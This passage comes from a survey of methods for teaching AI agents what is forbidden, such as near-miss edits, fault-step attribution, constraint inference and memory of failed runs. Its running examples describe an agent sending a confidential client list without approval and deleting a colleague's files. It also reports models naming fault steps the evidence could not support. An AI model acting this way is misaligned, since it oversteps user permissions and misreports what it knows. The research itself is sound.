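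Edits that leave the label unchanged produce near hits, which correct the opposite error by stopping a model from reacting to differences that don't matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses both kinds of edit to train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. A language model writes pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality that matters, and the reward model learns to prefer the better answer. Other pairs differ only in things that don't matter and are labeled as ties. The ties are necessary because an edit that makes an answer more accurate may also make it longer, and the reward model could otherwise learn to prefer length.

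*DynaCF* (2026) uses near hits to check reward models. It removes the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred answer, keeps the content, and measures whether the preference changes. If it has no valid edit for a pair, it sets the measured sensitivity to zero, so an untested pair looks the same as one that passed.

Someone still has to think of the features to vary. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to read training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns that shouldn't matter, each with a small piece of code that detects it. Language models have made all of this much less work than it was when people wrote every edit. But Gardner and colleagues had warned that automatically editing an example so that it crosses the boundary usually requires a model that can already do the task. Although this isn't a problem for film reviews, a model can't work out what a particular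 company lets its contractors see without being told the company's rules.

### Marking the step at fault

A person can mark the step that went wrong instead of labelling the whole run. Most of the evidence on this is about runs that failed rather than runs that did something forbidden, but the person marking them faces the same ambiguity.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 failed runs in which several AI agents had worked together.

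| Experts who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
|---|---|
| One | 56.1% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| All three | 16.2% |

The work took experts about 346 hours, or 72 minutes per run. According to In and colleagues, the experts disagreed because they had different ideas of what a good run would look like. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with writing code first.

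The experts had no common definition of a faulty step, which must account for some of the disagreement. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defined it for its experts as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Before they discussed the difficult cases, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The definition can also identify a failure to act as the faulty step. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, lets it through, the second is at fault because the run could still have recovered until then.

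Under another definition, from *DeFA* (2026), a step is at fault if replacing it with a correct one would have turned failure into success, and several steps may qualify. In the email example, several steps do, because the agent could have left out the list, written to someone else or asked for approval.

Automation would save most of the effort, but the step that looks most suspicious is often not the one that caused the trouble. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page and the agent spent later steps trying to recover. The failed recovery looks worse than the click. The paper's method gives each step a suspicion score, then adds part of the scores of later steps that relied on that step. With a small open model, it found the labelled step in 23 to 62 percent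 of runs, depending on the test collection, compared with 20 to 60 percent for the best competing method on the same model.

Letting an AI investigator restart a run at a suspect step and change what happened there helps a little. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the investigator identified the right step in 33.3 percent of cases, up from 30.3 percent when it could only read the record. Restarting a forbidden run requires a safe copy of the environment, so that the investigator doesn't send the client list again.

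### Giving the reason

The user could also explain the refusal. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) describes a protocol for this in which the learner predicts a label and justifies it with an earlier example. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher corrects it and names a feature that separates the two cases.

In the folder, the agent would propose deleting `minutes.tmp` because it resembles `cache.tmp`. The user would refuse and add that the file belongs to somebody else. That reason leaves eight rules instead of 12, as a near miss would. The reason helps much more when the refused file is a far miss, because the refusal alone then removes almost no rules, while the reason still removes half. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) proves that the number of mistakes such a learner makes has limits that don't depend on the number of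 features, even if the teacher is sometimes wrong.

A stated reason for forbidding an example helps only if it is the correct one and the learner can represent the feature it mentions. If an agent emails a list at eleven at night, the annoyed user may complain about the hour when the real objection is to sending the list at all. The agent will then send the list at nine the next morning.

Asking what the agent should have done instead may be safer. The experts who marked steps for In and colleagues wrote down a reason and an ideal action for each one. An ideal action is close to a near hit, because it describes something acceptable the agent could have done at that point. "Send the brief without the client list" and "get approval, then send it" lead to quite different rules, and a user can write either in a few seconds.

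### Reading a correction one feature at a time

Sometimes a person corrects a learner's behaviour directly, and the learner has to work out which part of the correction was intentional. Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee too high above a table, and a person pushes its arm down and accidentally tilts the cup. A robot that learns from everything that changed will wrongly infer that the person wants the cup tilted.

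In 2018 Andrea Bajcsy and her colleagues proposed that the robot should learn about only one feature at a time, because when real people correct a robot, they don't isolate exactly what they want to change. This reason comes from the paper's abstract, reprinted in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) by CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley. The robot picks the feature that the person's push changed most, adjusts how much it values that feature, and leaves the rest alone.

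Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, tested the idea with 12 people. In one task the robot held the cup at the right angle but too high, and in the other both the height and the angle were wrong. Learning one feature at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction on both tasks, and participants felt that they had to undo fewer mistakes. When both features were wrong, the robot's final estimate of what the person wanted was also more accurate.

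When only the height was wrong, the robot that learned one feature at a time did better at keeping the cup upright but learned the right height less accurately than the robot that learned from everything. The two methods didn't differ significantly in how much force people used or how long they spent correcting. Participants knew which method the robot was using, so they could adapt their pushes to it, which a user who corrects an agent in passing might not do.

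The method assumes that the largest change is the intended one. If the user in the email example rewrites the message, removes the list, adds a manager to the recipients and sends it in the morning, it isn't obvious which change is largest, and two may have been deliberate. The order of the corrections could help. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that learners which treat each correction separately miss information in how the corrections are connected.

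A robot will misinterpret a correction if it lacks the relevant feature. For example, a robot whose only features are height and angle will interpret a push away from a laptop as a preference about height or angle. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, observe that even robots that track their uncertainty make this mistake, because they compare their hypotheses with each other without checking whether any of them is correct.

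### When the record doesn't contain the answer

Chen and colleagues examined 184 failed runs from an earlier collection, which recorded only what the agents wrote, not the instructions or messages they received. They judged that in at least 21 percent of the runs, a developer couldn't reliably tell where the fault lay.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests this with planted faults. In each artificial run, one component picks a valid reference to the wrong record. Several steps later the system updates that record, and a final check fails. With the complete log, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each traced 97.2 percent of the faults to the right step. With a log that left out most of the content, five models still detected almost every failure, but none traced more than 0.5 percent to the right step. They usually picked the update, where the damage became visible. Real failures were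 much harder to trace, even with full logs. On 218 of the runs Chen and colleagues had collected, the five models found the decisive step 10 to 24 percent of the time, although Zhu and Pu had shortened the longest inputs.

They also built pairs of runs with different faults but identical visible logs. The only correct answer for these is that the evidence is insufficient, and the models were instructed to say so when it was. This is how often the models named a specific step anyway.

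| Model | With the basic instruction | When told to rule out other origins first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

The stricter instruction made some models decline more of the cases that did have an answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from 24 percent to 34 percent.

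The email agent faces the same situation with the confidential client. If the client's request is in a letter the agent has never seen, two runs can look identical to the agent even though the user approved one and forbade the other. No rule about the recorded features fits both labels, so the agent has to ask the user what was different.

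## Learning a policy from demonstrations of what not to do

An agent that knows exactly what was wrong with a run still has to decide what to do instead. If the only choice is whether to delete a file, knowing not to delete it is enough. But most tasks allow many actions at each step, and ruling out one of them does little to help the agent choose among the rest.

Researchers describe such an agent by its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each *state* the agent may be in. For an agent tidying a folder, a state might be the folder's contents and the file it has open. A *reward* is a number that scores an action in a state, and the agent's *return* is the total reward it collects over a run. To compare two policies, researchers often look at how frequently each one leads the agent to each pair of state and action. This is the policy's *visitation distribution*,

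d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(state s and action a at step t),

where the sum covers all steps from t = 0, and γ, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight. A single choice can change this distribution a great deal. An agent that opens a colleague's folder at the first step may spend the rest of the run in states that another agent never reaches.

### Why "be unlike this" is not enough

Suppose a task takes five steps, with ten possible actions at each. A correct demonstration picks out one of the 100,000 possible sequences, while a negative demonstration rules out one and leaves 99,999. If the agent tries to differ from the bad run as much as possible by taking a different action at every step, it still has 9^5 = 59,049 sequences to choose from, most of them useless. The right sequence may not be among them, because a bad run often gets most of its steps right.

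*UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) reports two attempts to train a policy on bad runs alone. One trained the policy to make the recorded actions less likely, and the other trained it to have a visitation distribution far from that of the bad runs. Both gave inconsistent results and failed to learn a correct policy.

A learner therefore needs something to keep it near useful behaviour, such as expert demonstrations, a known reward, or unlabelled recordings that include some good ones. It can also rely on the assumption that the person in the bad demonstration was trying to do the right thing.

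### Learning from failed attempts only

Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, relied on that last assumption. They wanted a robot to learn tasks its teacher couldn't do, so they gave it only failed attempts. *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2012) describes the method in more detail.

A person guides the robot's arm through the task and fails, then tries again and fails again. An ordinary imitation learner would fit a bell curve to the speeds it observed at each position and use the average. Grollman and Billard replace the bell curve with a "donut", which is twice a wide bell curve minus a narrower one with the same centre:

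donut(x) = 2 × wide(x) − narrow(x).

At the strongest setting, the two parts cancel at the centre, so the robot avoids the average of the failed speeds and tries a faster or slower one. The width of the hole depends on how much the attempts differ, so the robot explores widely where they differ a lot and mostly copies them where they agree.

This method treats disagreement between the attempts as a clue to where they went wrong. If a person makes the same mistake at the same point each time, the robot will start by copying it.

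The robot had two tasks, each of which used one joint and started from two failed demonstrations. It had to flip a foam block onto its end and launch a ball into a basket with a catapult. Nobody scored its attempts. It succeeded with the block after 4.2 attempts on average, compared with 5.2 for the people, and with the basket after 6.7, compared with 3.5.

Results were much worse in simulated tasks with more parameters to set. In one hard task with a single correct setting, Grollman and Billard compared several search methods on data from six people. For four of the six, the quickest method ignored most of the failures and searched around the person's last attempt. With one person's data, this method took an average of 335 tries, while a version that put a hole at every failed attempt took 6,547. Grollman and Billard point out that a cluster of failures is ambiguous, since the person may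 have thought success was close or may have already searched that area thoroughly.

Failed attempts can still help in harder tasks. In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard used a version of the method to teach a robot table tennis and found that the robot learned faster from people's failures than from random attempts.

This approach works because a failed throw is usually close to a good one. It would be dangerous after a forbidden deletion, which the agent shouldn't retry in any form.

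### Matching successes and departing from failures

If successful runs are also available, the learner can use them as its main reference. One way is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) define as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. The learner can then look for a policy that earns a high reward, even in situations the expert never faced.

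Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, if every action earns zero reward, every policy is equally good, including the expert's. *Maximum causal entropy*, which Gleave and Toyer call the most popular version of inverse reinforcement learning, deals with this by choosing a policy that matches the expert's averages on certain features and is otherwise as random as possible.

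Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*, added failed demonstrations to this method. The policy should match the successful runs and move away from the failed ones. Suppose successful runs delete ten of the user's temporary files and none of anyone else's, while failed runs delete ten of the user's and three of a colleague's. Both kinds of run delete the same number of the user's files, so the learner can move away from the failures only by deleting fewer of the colleague's. But if all the failed runs took place at night, and the time of day is one of the features, the learner will avoid working at night as well.

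On simulated and real robot data, the method learned faster and generalized better than maximum causal entropy trained only on successful runs, especially when there were few successful runs. Shiarlis and colleagues note that deliberate failures are sometimes easier to produce than successes.

Other papers combine failures with different sources of guidance. *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Li and Zhang) uses failed grasps to restrict which reward functions the learner considers, much as a refusal eliminates rules. *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) addresses tasks in which the agent seldom receives any reward. It gives the agent extra reward for behaving unlike its earlier failures, to guide it until it receives the task's own reward.

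### Inferring what experts avoid

A learner can sometimes infer what is forbidden without seeing any bad runs. If it knows what an expert wants and the expert keeps taking a longer route, the shorter one is probably forbidden. Scobee and Sastry (2019) turned this inference into a method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

They assume that the expert usually, but not always, picks a run with a high return. If R is a run's return, its probability is

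e^R / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted runs. Forbidding something removes runs from this sum, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without excluding anything the expert did. This is the size principle again, with each run weighted by how attractive it is.

Suppose an employee can free up disk space in three ways and prefers to use as few steps as possible, so R is minus the number of steps. The learner watches the employee delete their own temporary files three times.

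| Way to free up space | Steps | Expected share if everything is allowed | Support for a ban after three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the team's shared cache | 3 | 88% | 580 to 1 |
| Delete own temporary files | 5 | 12% | none, because the employee did this |
| Move old files to another drive | 10 | 0.1% | 1.002 to 1 |

The learner has strong evidence that the shared cache is off limits. It has almost no evidence about moving old files, because the employee had no reason to do that anyway.

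The same thing happened in Scobee and Sastry's first test, on a grid of 81 squares. From 100 simulated demonstrations, their method found several of the hidden constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even if it had been allowed.

In a second test, the method first learned how people normally cross an empty space from walks across it. Then 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, and the method correctly inferred that there was an obstacle in the middle. It also wrongly marked three allowed squares as forbidden.

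A learner that is allowed to forbid any combination of things will forbid everything the expert didn't do, since that always makes the demonstrations most probable. To prevent this, Scobee and Sastry add one simple constraint at a time and stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. When they set the threshold very low and gave the learner fewer than ten demonstrations, many of the constraints it found were false.

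Their method can infer a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it, so one careless expert can make it miss a real prohibition. It also assumes that actions have predictable results, though *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to cases where chance affects the results.

A constraint in this sense can be something forbidden or something impossible. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Similarly, the employee might avoid the shared cache only because their account can't open it.

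### Moving away from labelled bad runs

The robot with the catapult could keep trying until it succeeded, but an agent that handles other people's files shouldn't learn by trial and error. *Offline* methods learn only from existing recordings.

UNIQ, which Hoang, Mai and Varakantham published in October 2024, learns offline from a small set of bad runs and a large unlabelled set that mixes good and bad ones. It looks for the policy π that maximizes

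distance(d_π, d_bad) + H(π),

where d_π and d_bad are the visitation distributions of the policy and the bad runs, and H(π) measures how random the policy is. (The paper's proposition has a minus sign before H, but this appears to be a slip, since its starting formula gives a plus.)

UNIQ estimates how much more common each recorded step is in the bad runs than in the unlabelled runs, and learns a reward that is low for typical bad steps. The final policy copies actions from the unlabelled runs, giving more weight to those that lead to higher rewards. It can therefore differ from the bad runs only in ways that already appear in the unlabelled runs.

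Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on simulated robots that had to reach a goal or press a button while avoiding hazards. Each run had a return for doing the task and a cost for breaking safety rules, and a run counted as bad if its cost was above a threshold. The results below list the return first and the cost second, for an unlabelled set of 400 safe runs and 1,600 unsafe ones.

| Task | Copying all unlabelled runs | UNIQ | Copying only safe runs |
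|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 27.1 / 48.8 | 23.4 / 27.1 | 25.9 / 26.0 |
| Car robot, goal | 34.1 / 52.0 | 27.9 / 31.0 | 26.2 / 23.6 |
| Point robot, button | 29.2 / 118.7 | 10.3 / 19.1 | 16.4 / 29.1 |
| Car robot, button | 21.0 / 191.4 | 5.1 / 65.8 | 4.4 / 56.7 |

UNIQ greatly reduced the cost on every task, even though no runs were labelled as safe. But it overcorrected on the point robot's button task, where its cost and return were both lower than those of a policy trained only on safe runs. The unsafe runs on that task had high returns because they pressed buttons well, so avoiding them also meant avoiding some useful behaviour.

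### Weighing good data against bad

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, add a few labelled good runs. Their method, ContraDICE, looks for the visitation distribution d that minimizes

KL(d ‖ d_good) − α KL(d ‖ d_bad).

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average of log(d / d_good) over the steps the policy takes, and it is zero when the two distributions match. The weight α sets how much avoiding the bad runs matters compared with imitating the good ones.

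Subtracting one distance from another usually makes a minimum hard to find, because a learner that keeps improving its policy step by step can get stuck at a poor solution. Written out as sums over all pairs of state and action, though, this objective is

(1 − α) Σ d log d − Σ d log d_good + α Σ d log d_bad.

The good and bad distributions are fixed, so the last two sums are linear in d. Only the first sum curves, and it curves upward when α is less than 1. The problem is then *convex*, meaning that it has a single minimum, which a learner can reach by continuing downhill. When α is exactly 1, the curved part disappears, leaving an ordinary reward that favours steps more common in the good runs than in the bad ones. Above 1, the first sum curves downward and the learner is no longer guaranteed to reach the minimum. The argument depends on both distances containing the same d log d term, and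 Hoang and colleagues note that it can fail for other measures of distance, even with a small α.

Keeping α below 1 also stops the agent from choosing an action just because it is rare. Suppose a task has a single step, and one action makes up one in a million of the steps in both the good and the bad data. A policy that always took this action would score (1 − α) × log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 × (1 − α). Lower scores are better, so this is a heavy penalty when α is small. If α is above 1, the score is negative and falls further for rarer actions, so the agent would choose actions that hardly anyone had ever taken.

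The best policy for a one-step task is also easy to work out. With α = 0.5, each action's probability is proportional to the square of its share of the good data, divided by its share of the bad data.

| What the agent does with a file | Share of good data | Share of bad data | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives it | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| Asks, then deletes it | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| Deletes it without asking | 10% | 40% | 1% |

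The agent almost stops deleting files without asking. It also archives files half as often as in the good runs. This is because asking first is a much clearer sign of a good run than archiving, which is equally common in both sets.

In longer tasks, ContraDICE trains one classifier to recognize steps from the good runs and another to recognize steps from the bad ones. It combines their outputs into a score for each recorded step, estimates which steps lead to high scores later, and copies those more often.

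### How much the bad runs helped

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on nine simulated tasks with two data sets each. Four tasks involved walking or running, four involved using a robotic hand, for example to hammer a nail or open a door, and one took place in a kitchen. The learner had just one labelled expert run. It also had 10 labelled bad runs for each walking or running task and 25 for each of the others, plus a large unlabelled set of mostly poor runs. The unlabelled set included 30 expert runs for each walking or running task, 100 for each hand task and one for the kitchen task.

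In the scores below, 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 roughly to an expert. SMODICE, ILID, ReCOIL and SafeDICE are earlier methods, and DWBC-GB is a method that Hoang and colleagues adapted to use bad runs.

| Method | Labelled runs it uses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the one expert run | Good | 2.9 |
| Copying the unlabelled runs | None | 26.4 |
| SMODICE | Good | 21.2 |
| ILID | Good | 32.4 |
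| ReCOIL | Good | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE without bad runs | Good | 78.8 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| DWBC-GB | Good and bad | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | 94.1 |

ContraDICE had the highest average on 17 of the 18 data sets. SafeDICE had no labelled expert run to learn from, so its low score isn't a fair measure of how well it uses bad runs. The best evidence that bad runs help is that ContraDICE scored about 15 points higher with them than without them. Most of that gain came from data sets on which the version without bad runs did poorly. On one data set that involved moving an object with the robotic hand, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1. On one of the door-opening data sets, it barely changed because both versions were already at expert level.

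A single bad run was enough for good performance, and ten were enough for the best performance on the movement and hand tasks. Without any bad runs, the learner needed three to five expert runs to do as well. Hoang and colleagues estimate from this that two to five bad runs are worth about one good run. Most of the α values they used were between 0.3 and 0.6. They also tried values of 1 and above with a modified objective, but the results were poor overall.

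### How different the bad runs were

How many bad runs are as useful as one good run probably depends on these particular data sets. The bad runs came from random movements, partly trained policies, human recordings and imitations of those recordings. The labelled bad runs were a sample of the poor runs that made up most of the unlabelled set, so nearly everything in that set either resembled them or came from an expert. The bad labels therefore helped the learner find the hidden expert runs. They would help much less if the unlabelled set contained many other kinds of useless behaviour.

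Nothing in the ContraDICE tests was forbidden either. A bad run was one that did the task badly, and the score measured only how well the learner did the task. UNIQ's tests are closer to what a user of an AI agent would care about, because its unsafe runs often did the task well but broke a safety rule. But those runs came from a policy trained without regard for safety, which may have moved differently from the safe policy throughout a run.

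Neither set of tests used near misses, such as a good run with one forbidden step. Suppose an agent tidies a folder in 200 steps, and one of them deletes a colleague's file. Both methods would put all 200 steps in the bad set, since neither receives a label for the step at fault. With plenty of good runs for comparison, ContraDICE could learn that the other 199 steps are harmless, because they would be just as common in the good set. With only one good run, many harmless steps would appear only in the bad set by chance, and the agent might learn to avoid them. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that extracting the good actions a bad run may contain is an unsolved problem for UNIQ.

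A direct test would pair each good 200-step run with a copy that differs in one forbidden step. It would then measure how often the trained agent takes that step and whether it still does the other 199.

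## Negative examples and failed runs in a language model's context

ContraDICE uses bad runs as training data. Most people who use a language-model agent can't train it, but they can add examples to its *context*, the text the model reads before it acts. Agents can also write notes about their own failed runs and read those notes during later tasks.

### When negative examples make the answer worse

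A correctly labelled negative example can mislead a language model, although it can't mislead candidate elimination. In *Abductive Logical Rule Induction*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o (2024) a few images that followed a hidden rule, such as that a sunflower faces the sun, and asked it to state the rule. The negative images broke at least one of the rule's conditions. Two people compared each answer with the correct rule, and these are the shares they judged completely correct.

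| Images available | Plain prompt, positives only | Plain prompt, all images | Step-by-step prompt, positives only | Step-by-step prompt, all images | With a logic program, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 positive, 1 negative | 20% | 11% | 37% | 38% | 53% |
| 3 positive, 3 negative | 31% | 12% | 27% | 19% | 64% |
| 5 positive, 1 negative | 38% | 15% | 42% | 37% | 58% |
| 5 positive, 5 negative | 38% | 14% | 42% | 34% | 63% |

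With the plain prompt, adding negative images cut the share of correct rules by nearly half or more in every row. With a prompt that led the model through the task step by step, adding negative images made almost no difference to that share in the first row and lowered it in the other three.

Peng and colleagues think the model didn't treat the negative images as constraints its rule had to satisfy. It added exceptions to the rule to account for them, and sometimes contradicted itself. It was also unclear what was wrong in many of these images. In one task, the positive images show a golden dog playing with a cat. In the negative ones, the dog is black or white, the cat is a tabby, and the animals are hostile to each other. The correct rule concerns the dog's colour and the playing, but a model could easily add that the cat must not be a tabby.

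The last column shows the results when a logic program enforced the labels. The language model lists the facts it detects in each image and suggests a form for the rule. The program then searches for a rule of that form that covers the positive images and excludes the negative ones. If the model suggests "dogs are blue", the program uses only the form of that sentence and may return "cats are yellow". If the program finds no rule that fits, the model checks its facts again.

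This method produced the most correct rules in every row, though the table doesn't include a version of it without negative images. The best evidence that negatives helped it is in the last two rows, where adding four more raised the share of correct rules from 58 to 63 percent. The gain is modest, and three images of each kind did just as well. The same four images slightly lowered the results of both ordinary prompts.

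### Learning a boundary from many labels

Models do better when they don't have to interpret images and can see many more examples. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) reused an experiment that Piantadosi and colleagues ran on people in 2016. The learner sees a few objects at a time, such as a medium blue rectangle, decides which ones are "wudsy", and then sees the correct labels. After 25 sets, it has seen about 75 objects, some wudsy and some not.

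On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 was right 98.7 percent of the time for rules that join features with words like "and", "or" and "not", compared with 93.2 percent for people. For rules that depend on the other objects in the set, such as "the only blue object", it scored 73.7 percent and people scored 79.2. Every learner saw both positive and negative labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the negative labels contributed.

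GPT-4 was much worse at stating the rule. Its answer was equivalent to the correct rule for 15 of the 34 simpler rules and none of the 78 others. A Bayesian program with built-in logical operators found 82 percent of the simpler rules. When the rule was "blue or small", GPT-4's final answer was "small triangle or rectangle", which fits only 70 percent of the labels it had seen. Loo and colleagues observe that it tended to string together features of earlier positive examples.

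The rules GPT-4 stated agreed with more than 95 percent of the labels it gave when it stated them, so they weren't just poor descriptions of a better rule it was using. A user who has shown an agent many files could therefore ask it to state the rule. If it answers with a long list of the kinds of file it has already seen, it may well be wrong about the next kind.

### Adding examples to a definition

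Users who give an agent examples have usually already told it something about the task. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how much examples add to a written definition. Their criteria, such as the use of the active voice and the timing of a joke, came from fields including comedy, press releases and peer review.

A model reads the definition, with or without examples, and labels texts "yes" or "no". It then sees 30 of these labelled texts without the definition, tries to write down the rule behind them, and applies that rule to new texts. *Recovery* is how much information the new labels give about the labels the model would have given those texts after reading the original definition and any examples. It ranges from 0 to 1 bit, and reaches 1 only if the rule reproduces a set of labels that is half yes and half no.

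Across 236 criteria, recovery was .046 bits with the definition alone and .048 with examples added. The selection procedure kept only examples that seemed to help a smaller model, and it kept none for 131 of the criteria. But even if the whole gain came from the other 105, it would be less than .01 bits for each.

Spangher and colleagues then tried several other ways to choose the examples. The table below shows the average changes in recovery, though the criteria and models differ between rows.

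| Examples added to the definition | Change in recovery, in bits |
|---|---|
| Up to five that moved a smaller model towards labels two larger models agreed on | +.002 |
| Three yes and three no, from the texts that the definition conveyed worst | +.001 |
| Three pairs of very similar texts with opposite labels | +.004 |
| Two yes and two no, chosen at random | +.006 |

No way of choosing or writing examples did better than arbitrary examples with the same kind of label.

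The pairs of similar texts are the closest thing here to near misses, but they had only a small effect. This may be because Spangher and colleagues measured similarity by shared sequences of letters, and two jokes can share most of their letters while differing in several ways that matter. The labels also came from the model's own reading of the definition, so they gave it no new information about what anyone wanted. The refusal of `team.tmp`, by contrast, helped the agent because the user knew something that the agent didn't.

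One test by Spangher and colleagues did use labels that the model couldn't have worked out from a definition. Models had to recognize pieces by a particular humour writer, using either six pieces by that author and six by others or a description of the author's voice. Averaged over the two largest models in each of two families, accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher with the examples than with a description of the same length, less than the 5 points they had set in advance as a meaningful gain. Accuracy fell to chance when they replaced the author's pieces with somebody else's, so the models were learning from the examples, but they learned about as much from the description.

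The labels did affect the larger models' judgments. When Spangher and colleagues swapped the "satisfies" and "does not satisfy" headings above a set of examples, recovery with Llama-70B fell .013 bits below its level with the definition alone. The model also rejected every new text for 202 of 449 criteria, up from 121 with the definition alone. Real examples with the correct labels reduced that count to 92, and much of their benefit came from getting the model to accept at least some texts.

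A more basic problem is that a model asked to write its own negative examples may write ones that it then judges to be positive. For a criterion about absurdist humour, three models each wrote two examples meant to be absurdist and two meant not to be. Each model then judged all four of its examples to be absurdist.

### What an agent can keep from a failed run

A failed run records how the world responded to an agent's actions, so it can give the agent information that the agent couldn't have produced itself. The agent can keep the full record and reread it during a similar task. It can also compare the run with a successful one and look for where the two diverged. If they were identical until then, the failed run is close to a near miss. The agent can also turn the failure into a short rule, such as "do not open the same product page twice".

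The rule is the quickest to read, but it commits the agent to one explanation of the failure. If that explanation is wrong and the agent has kept only the rule, it can no longer check the record.

### When a lesson gets in the way

Advice drawn from a failure is often useful only when the same failure is happening again. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of advice to broaden a search that keeps returning nothing relevant. An agent that always has this advice in its context must decide at every step whether it applies.

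In one test, an agent shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store. Its context contained rules for recovering from failures, which an earlier method called ACE had learned from another shopping task. The agent found a product that matched the request but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

The same problem lowered average scores. When Ji and colleagues removed the lessons about failures from ACE's advice, the average reward on new WebShop tasks rose from 0.335 to 0.391. On Mind2Web Replay, in which agents work through recorded website tasks, the share of steps completed rose from 56.2 to 64.3 percent. The failure lessons therefore did more harm when the failure they described was absent than good when it occurred. ACE's advice as a whole still helped, since an agent given no advice scored 0.186 on WebShop and completed 42.1 percent of the steps on Mind2Web Replay.

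Ji and colleagues' system, Sentry, keeps the lessons out of the agent's context until a monitor detects signs of trouble in the agent's last five steps, such as a repeated search or a claim that nothing on the page supports. The monitor then shows the agent up to five lessons from similar failures. It checks the next ten steps and adds a new lesson to the collection only if the agent has recovered.

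To test whether timing matters, Ji and colleagues gave Sentry a fixed collection of lessons and changed only when the agent could see them.

| What the agent received | WebShop reward | Mind2Web Replay steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.186 | 42.1% |
| Help from the monitor, but no stored lessons | 0.251 | 53.3% |
| The same, plus lessons that match the current failure | 0.364 | 65.1% |
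| The same, plus the whole collection at all times | 0.296 | 59.9% |

Always showing the whole collection removed more than half of the gain from the lessons in WebShop and slightly less than half in Mind2Web Replay. Some of this loss may come from the extra text rather than from misapplied advice. A comparison with harmless notes of the same length would have helped separate the two causes.

Advice from outside the agent's memory can also do harm if it comes at the wrong time. An earlier monitor called AgentGuard warns an agent when its actions leave the page unchanged. In one WebShop task, the warning got the agent to stop a useless series of searches. In another, the page stayed the same because the agent was correctly selecting the options the customer wanted. The warning made it leave the page, and it later bought the product without those options.

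An agent in WebShop earns partial credit for a product that meets only some of the requirements, though many customers would rather have no product than the wrong one. Higher reward therefore doesn't necessarily mean that customers got what they wanted. In a separate comparison on 100 tasks, the agent bought something in 23 tasks on its own and in 79 with Sentry, but the number of purchases that earned full reward rose only from 6 to 14.

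### How a wrong lesson can come back

If an agent follows a wrong rule for a while, it may relearn the rule after someone deletes it. Suppose the user refuses to let the agent delete `minutes.tmp` because it belongs to a colleague. The file is also recent, and the agent wrongly concludes that it must leave recent files alone and stores that as a rule. For the next month it deletes only old files. The user then removes the rule. But when the agent reviews its records for new lessons, it finds dozens of successful runs in which it deleted only old files, and it writes the same rule again.

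Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. They tested four kinds of memory with three language models. The agents shopped in WebShop and did household tasks in ALFWorld and simple science tasks in ScienceWorld. After each agent had practised for ten rounds, Wang and colleagues measured its success on tasks it hadn't practised. These are the averages for the three models.

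| What the agent keeps | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.5% | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| Records of its runs | 74.0% | 48.0% | 38.5% |
| Rules and summaries drawn from its runs | 73.4% | 40.3% | 33.2% |
| Both | 70.2% | 44.5% | 33.3% |
| Records only, with temporary advice written for each task | 82.7% | 51.2% | 45.8% |

The last row is Wang and colleagues' own method, Anti-Persistence. It keeps the records of all runs, good and bad. When a new task arrives, the agent can read similar records directly or use them to write advice for that task. The agent discards the advice after the task, so a mistaken rule can't be reused directly.

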